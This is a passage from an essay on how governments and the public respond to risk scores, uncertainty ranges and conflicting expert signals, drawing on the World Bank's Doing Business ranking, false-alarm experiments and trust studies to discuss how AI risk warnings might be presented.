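Officials will still want a short summary at the top of the page. One option is to convert the disagreement into a probability, as the New York Fed does. They can use a percentage in a cost calculation, and later events can provide evidence against it. But a percentage leaves out the reason for the warning. In 2023, a minister who saw only "71 percent" would not have learned that the Fed was fighting inflation or that the debt burden might matter.

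Estimating a probability also requires a long record. The Fed's economists fitted their equation to decades of monthly interest rates and a list of recessions. Epoch has a couple of rounds of hand-marked tasks and no list of AI disasters, so anyone who turned its 17-point gap into a chance of catastrophe would have to make up the equation's constants.

Another option is to print the spread beside the score. The two invented countries would then appear as "5, spread 0" and "5, spread 8", so readers could tell them apart. This takes up almost no room and doesn't require a theory of what causes disasters.

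An alarm based on disagreement needs measures that share a scale, however. Astra's index score and its 65 percent for office work are in different units, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless, as adding R to the number of infections was. Epoch could convert both into rankings, but a ranking of six models would lose most of the detail. Even a well-made spread shows only that the measures disagree, so somebody would still have to explain why.

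The last option is to publish the dissent. US Supreme Court justices who disagree with a ruling can publish their reasons with it, and the Fed names the members of its rate-setting committee who vote against a decision. A panel on AI could do the same with a summary such as, "Seven of us think the two models are about equally capable. Two think the benchmarks overstate Astra, and will change their minds if it matches Fable on 100 new tasks marked by outsiders."

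Reading a panel's disagreements takes longer than reading a single number, and ministers can quote whichever experts suit them. A panel member who works for an AI company may dissent to protect the company, or keep quiet for the same reason. Publishing names and employers would expose some of these conflicts of interest, but it might discourage people who would speak frankly in private.

For AI, publishing dissent is probably worth those drawbacks at present, as long as each side has to name the evidence that would change its mind. The minister could then pay for the 100 tasks and learn something within weeks. If the panel kept a record of who had been right, it would also begin to collect the data needed to estimate a probability.

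## How governments and the public respond to scores, ranges and conflicting signals

A published dissent helps a minister only if she reads it and still trusts the people who wrote it. Researchers have tested parts of this claim. The evidence that a single score can influence governments comes mostly from a ranking of countries by how easy it is to do business in them. The evidence on false alarms, ranges and disagreement comes from experiments on students, online volunteers and readers of the BBC's website.

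### A ranking that governments chased

The World Bank used to rank nearly every country by how easy it was to do business there. Its *Doing Business* ranking was a composite index that combined measures such as the time and cost of registering a company. The ranks were only ordinal, so they showed the order of countries but not the size of the differences between them.

The World Bank had published its Doing Business data since the early 2000s but first ranked every country in 2006. Its staff expected ranks to put more pressure on governments than data alone, writing in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) looked for evidence that they were right.

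A search of English-language news from 2016 found 51 stories, covering 26 countries, in which senior officials talked about the ranking. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted to climb from 109th to 40th, and Vladimir Putin had ordered Russia to get from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. A search like this finds only governments that cared about the ranking, so it can't show how many ignored it. Still, presidents seem unlikely to set similar targets for the Doomsday Clock.

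A leader could promise a rank because the Bank published the measures behind it, so officials knew what to change. Narendra Modi promised to raise India's rank soon after he became prime minister in 2014. About a month later, a government department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's list of measures. India cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one, and later rose from 130th to 100th in one year. Modi's government also created a ranking of India's own states, and his finance minister used the state ranking to attack an opponent before a state election.

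More than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere. Each reform also moved them up about one place, compared with half a place for other countries, which suggests that the committees picked reforms that counted towards the rank. Governments that wanted to rise in the ranking were probably more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

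### Did the rank itself matter?

A government might cut red tape because firms want it to, even without a ranking. Doshi and colleagues therefore compared four measures of how hard it is to start a company before and after the ranking began in 2006. All four were lower afterward, but they had already been falling. After allowing for that trend, only two showed an extra improvement. The cost was about 5 percent lower, and the number of official steps about 2 percent lower, than the trend and the previous year's level would predict. If the ranking had no effect, results that strong would still occur by chance roughly one time in 15.

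The test was also hard to pass, because the Bank had published lists of the best and worst performers a year before the full ranking, which would blur any sudden change. But the Bank ranked every country at the same time, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and anything else that made governments deregulate around 2006 would look like an effect of the ranking. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, which seems fair.

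Their experiment on investors is narrower in scope but gives clearer evidence. They recruited 150 American investment professionals and gave them all the same growth, inflation, unemployment and income figures for an unnamed country. The figures were India's. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third got no rank. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

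Investors who saw the rank of 30 scored the country 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. The economies were otherwise identical, so the rank must have caused the difference. Most of the difference came from the bad rank lowering scores. Investors who saw no rank scored the country about a point higher than those who saw 130, though this gap shrank to 0.6 points and became less certain after adjusting for the investors' jobs and experience. Investors who saw the good rank scored the country only 0.15 points higher than those who saw no rank, which could easily be chance.

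Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment on the Indian public. They told every participant that India ranked 130th, but varied the rank they gave for China. When China's stated rank was high, participants thought it more important to improve India's position. The ranking therefore worked partly by making people compare their country with a rival. A clock for the whole world can't do this because it doesn't rank governments against each other. A ranking of countries or companies by their AI safeguards would be closer to *Doing Business*, and might embarrass those at the bottom into acting.

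An AI risk score might also fail to prompt governments to act in the way *Doing Business* did. Modi could tell voters that a higher rank would attract investment, so climbing seemed to be in India's own interest. Acting on a warning about AI may mean slowing down an industry that a government hopes will bring in money, while much of the benefit goes to other countries.

### How the ranking ended

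*Doing Business* influenced governments even though its accuracy was in doubt. The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett had found that the World Bank's figures, which described formal rules, were largely unrelated to what firms reported experiencing. Some firms in badly ranked countries got building permits faster than firms in well-ranked ones. In 2013 a review panel advised the Bank to drop the ranks, but the Bank kept them because it believed they worked.

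In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to undermine Chile's socialist government, then took the claim back. Sandefur and Wadhwa thought in *Chart of the Week #3* that Romer's theory probably wasn't credible, but they didn't find the ranking's numbers credible either.

The World Bank suspended its Doing Business report in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale had found that staff, under pressure from the Bank's leadership, changed China's data in the 2018 edition, which put China in 78th place instead of 85th. Investigators also found improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia and other countries in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when staff changed the Chinese data, rejected the findings about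 her role.

The more a score matters to governments, the more reason they have to pressure the people who produce it. India openly lobbied the World Bank for a better rank, which was legitimate, but the same motive can lead to hidden pressure. An AI score that affected investment or regulation would need protection from the companies and countries it rated.

The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, Business Ready (B-READY), gives no overall rank. Its first edition, in October 2024, gave each of 50 economies separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how easily firms can deal with both in practice. If governments pay less attention to B-READY than they did to *Doing Business*, the lack of a rank may be one reason, but so may the smaller number of countries covered and the damage to the Bank's reputation.

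### False alarms on icy roads

In Shapiro and Cohen's model, a plant manager stops hiring guards once she expects too many false alarms, but the model could not show how real people respond. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested people's responses with a game about winter roads. The paper draws on LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which describes the experiment in detail.

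LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 University of Washington students who each managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night but $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20 percent.

Every student saw a temperature forecast, and most also got advice from a computer on whether to salt. LeClerc made the computer more cautious for some students than for others, so that it gave different numbers of false alarms. About half of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage. He scored each decision by its expected cost, so that lucky guesses didn't count:

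| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Share of warnings that were false | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got no advice also averaged $1,084, so the computer that warned most readily did not help those who saw only its advice. Students also trusted its forecasts least. But reducing false alarms helped only a little. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent saved $17 a night, which could be chance, while showing the percentage at the 20 percent threshold saved $59. Showing the percentage also made students more likely to follow the advice.

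Even with the percentage, the students were not good managers. Salting every night without looking at a forecast would have cost $1,000, less than any of the groups that had only advice spent. Following the 20 percent rule exactly would have cost $920.

In experiments with a similar game, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found that more people took the precaution when given a probability than when given a flat recommendation. The recommendations sounded more certain than they were, so they lost more credibility when nothing happened. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

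These results support adding a number to a threat level. "Severe" on its own is rather like the computer's flat advice, and a security manager might respond better to "severe, with an 80 to 90 percent chance of an attack within six months".

The lesson for divergence alarms is less clear. They depend on explanation, and in both research projects, explaining how the probabilities led to the advice was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities themselves. But the students' explanations only justified the advice, whereas an explanation of why two AI tests conflict might help an official decide which one to doubt. Attaching a probability to each possible explanation would probably help.

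Warnings of catastrophe would test people's patience far more than warnings of ice do. In the game, it froze on 18 of the 60 nights, and the students found out immediately whether they should have salted. A precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 percent. If the chance is just over 1 percent, about 99 of every 100 justified warnings will be followed by no catastrophe. The highest false alarm rate in the game was 68 percent, so we can't tell from it whether anyone would still heed warnings after 50 false alarms in a row. Another of LeClerc's experiments gives some reason for concern, because students who started with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

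### Ranges, caveats and trust

Experts often leave out uncertainty because they worry that admitting it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this worry is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a study of 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

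In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.5 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The range did not affect trust in the report's writers, but the sentence lowered it from about 4.6 to 4.2.

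Across all four online experiments, printing a range beside the main figure reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source. Even on immigration, where people disagreed strongly, those who disliked immigration reacted to the range much as others did. In the BBC test, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure as much as other readers did.

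In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people statistics about Covid-19 and found nearly the same thing. Showing a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

An official who publishes a percentage for AI risk probably risks little by adding a range. Doomsday clocks have a more basic problem, because nobody could say what a range of 60 to 110 seconds to midnight meant.

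But readers may not learn much from the range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its width, people's sense of the number's uncertainty hardly changed. The unemployment range ran only about 5 percent either side of the main figure. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, so the top was 48 times the bottom. A minister who skims both ranges alike would miss how little the experts agree. Statisticians could also, in principle, find out exactly how many people were out of work, but no one can do that for the chance of a future catastrophe.

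Warning that "our measures disagree" without saying by how much may reduce trust. A rating such as "substantial, with poor visibility" is similarly vague, and might have lost Britain's terrorism analysts some trust in 2005.

A caveat that gives a reason may do better. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. When the lead scientist acknowledged the research's limitations, the students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and did not think the scientist less expert. A caveat such as "We marked only 11 tasks" gives a reason, and so gives a reader more information than "the result could be higher or lower".

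### When two sources disagree

Suppose a minister asks two equally respected institutes for the chance of a major AI accident within five years. Both might answer "between 10 and 30 percent", or one might answer 10 percent and the other 30 percent. She has about as much reason to be unsure in either case, but people generally prefer vague answers that agree to precise answers that conflict.

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found in three studies that people preferred vague sources to contradictory ones and thought them more credible. He suggests that disagreement makes people wonder whether either source deserves trust. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept two vague answers and remain unsure. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) similarly distinguishes doubt about the facts from doubt about the people reporting them.

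Smithson found that people markedly disliked conflict between sources when they stood to gain something, but were split almost evenly when the outcome was bad, as it always is in a warning. If the bad outcome was very likely, they preferred the conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. So an official may be more willing to hear conflicting warnings than conflicting good news, but if hope is the reason, she may also settle on the lower estimate. Conflict also damaged the sources' credibility whether the outcome was good or bad, so a panel that publishes its dissent could lose some authority even if people keep reading its reports.

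Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025), in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, found that people's dislike of conflicting information depends on the alternative. Participants chose between small certain sums of money and larger uncertain ones. Sometimes the chance of winning was a range, such as 25 to 75 percent, and sometimes one source gave 25 percent and another gave 75. Participants treated the two kinds of gamble alike when the alternative was a certain sum, but when they had to choose between a range and a conflict with the same numbers, they overwhelmingly chose the range.

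If ministers behave in the same way, they may treat a divergence alarm presented alone like any other uncertain news, but they will prefer a neat range if another adviser offers one for the same danger. Officials who deal with AI already have clocks, expert percentages and benchmark indices to choose from, so they will usually have alternatives to the alarm. Its makers could reduce this disadvantage by printing the range first and explaining the disagreement underneath. However, betting small sums in a laboratory is very different from setting policy, and Dan and colleagues did not test a choice between conflicting signals and a single exact score.

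People may also draw the wrong conclusion from conflicting results. *How the public and scientists perceive advancement of knowledge* reports that when one new study found a positive link between two things and another found a negative one, some members of the public said that "we know less" than before. But a second result never removes information, even if it shows that the first deserved less confidence. Telling people that the studies had different sample sizes, or that some other factor might explain the conflict, did not change their minds. Members of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences were less likely than the public to think that nothing new had been learned.

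A scientist might see the 17-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's hand-marked tasks, for example, as a reason to run more tests. An official without scientific training might conclude that nobody knows how to measure AI and stop reading the results. A warning could guard against this by starting with what both measures agree on, such as that the two models are at or near the top, and then describing the gap.

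### Officials as readers

None of these experiments tested ministers, and the little evidence about officials is mixed. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who asked a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013 what he was supposed to do with models that contradicted each other. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he told them. Walsh was referring to 61 models of a storm's track, far more evidence than two AI test results, but many busy officials would sympathise.

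The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, asked a small focus group to read several statements about scientific uncertainty. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) reports that some technical policymakers in the group preferred to know the source and size of the uncertainty, and whether the risk was more likely to be overestimated or underestimated. Others wanted only the likely direction of the error, in words. Most participants' confidence in EFSA stayed the same, though statements they found unclear seemed to reduce it.

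These people already dealt with EFSA often, and the group was too small for firm conclusions. But their disagreement suggests that no single format will suit every official. A one-line warning with the details underneath would let Walsh stop after the first line and a technical adviser read on.

Researchers could test this with civil servants who work on technology. Each official would get one of three briefings on the invented country with scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1: "5 out of 10", "5, spread 8", or all four scores with the possible explanations. The officials would then divide a fixed budget between independent testing, compulsory incident reporting and emergency planning, or leave it unspent. A second round could add an adviser who replaces the conflicting scores with a single one, to see whether the alarm still affects the officials' choices.

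The experiment would be cheap and would measure decisions rather than feelings of trust. But it couldn't reproduce the pressure officials face from voters, companies and the finance ministry when they spend real money. To study decisions made under that pressure, researchers would have to follow actual warnings and record what each department spent afterwards, as Doshi and colleagues did with business reforms.
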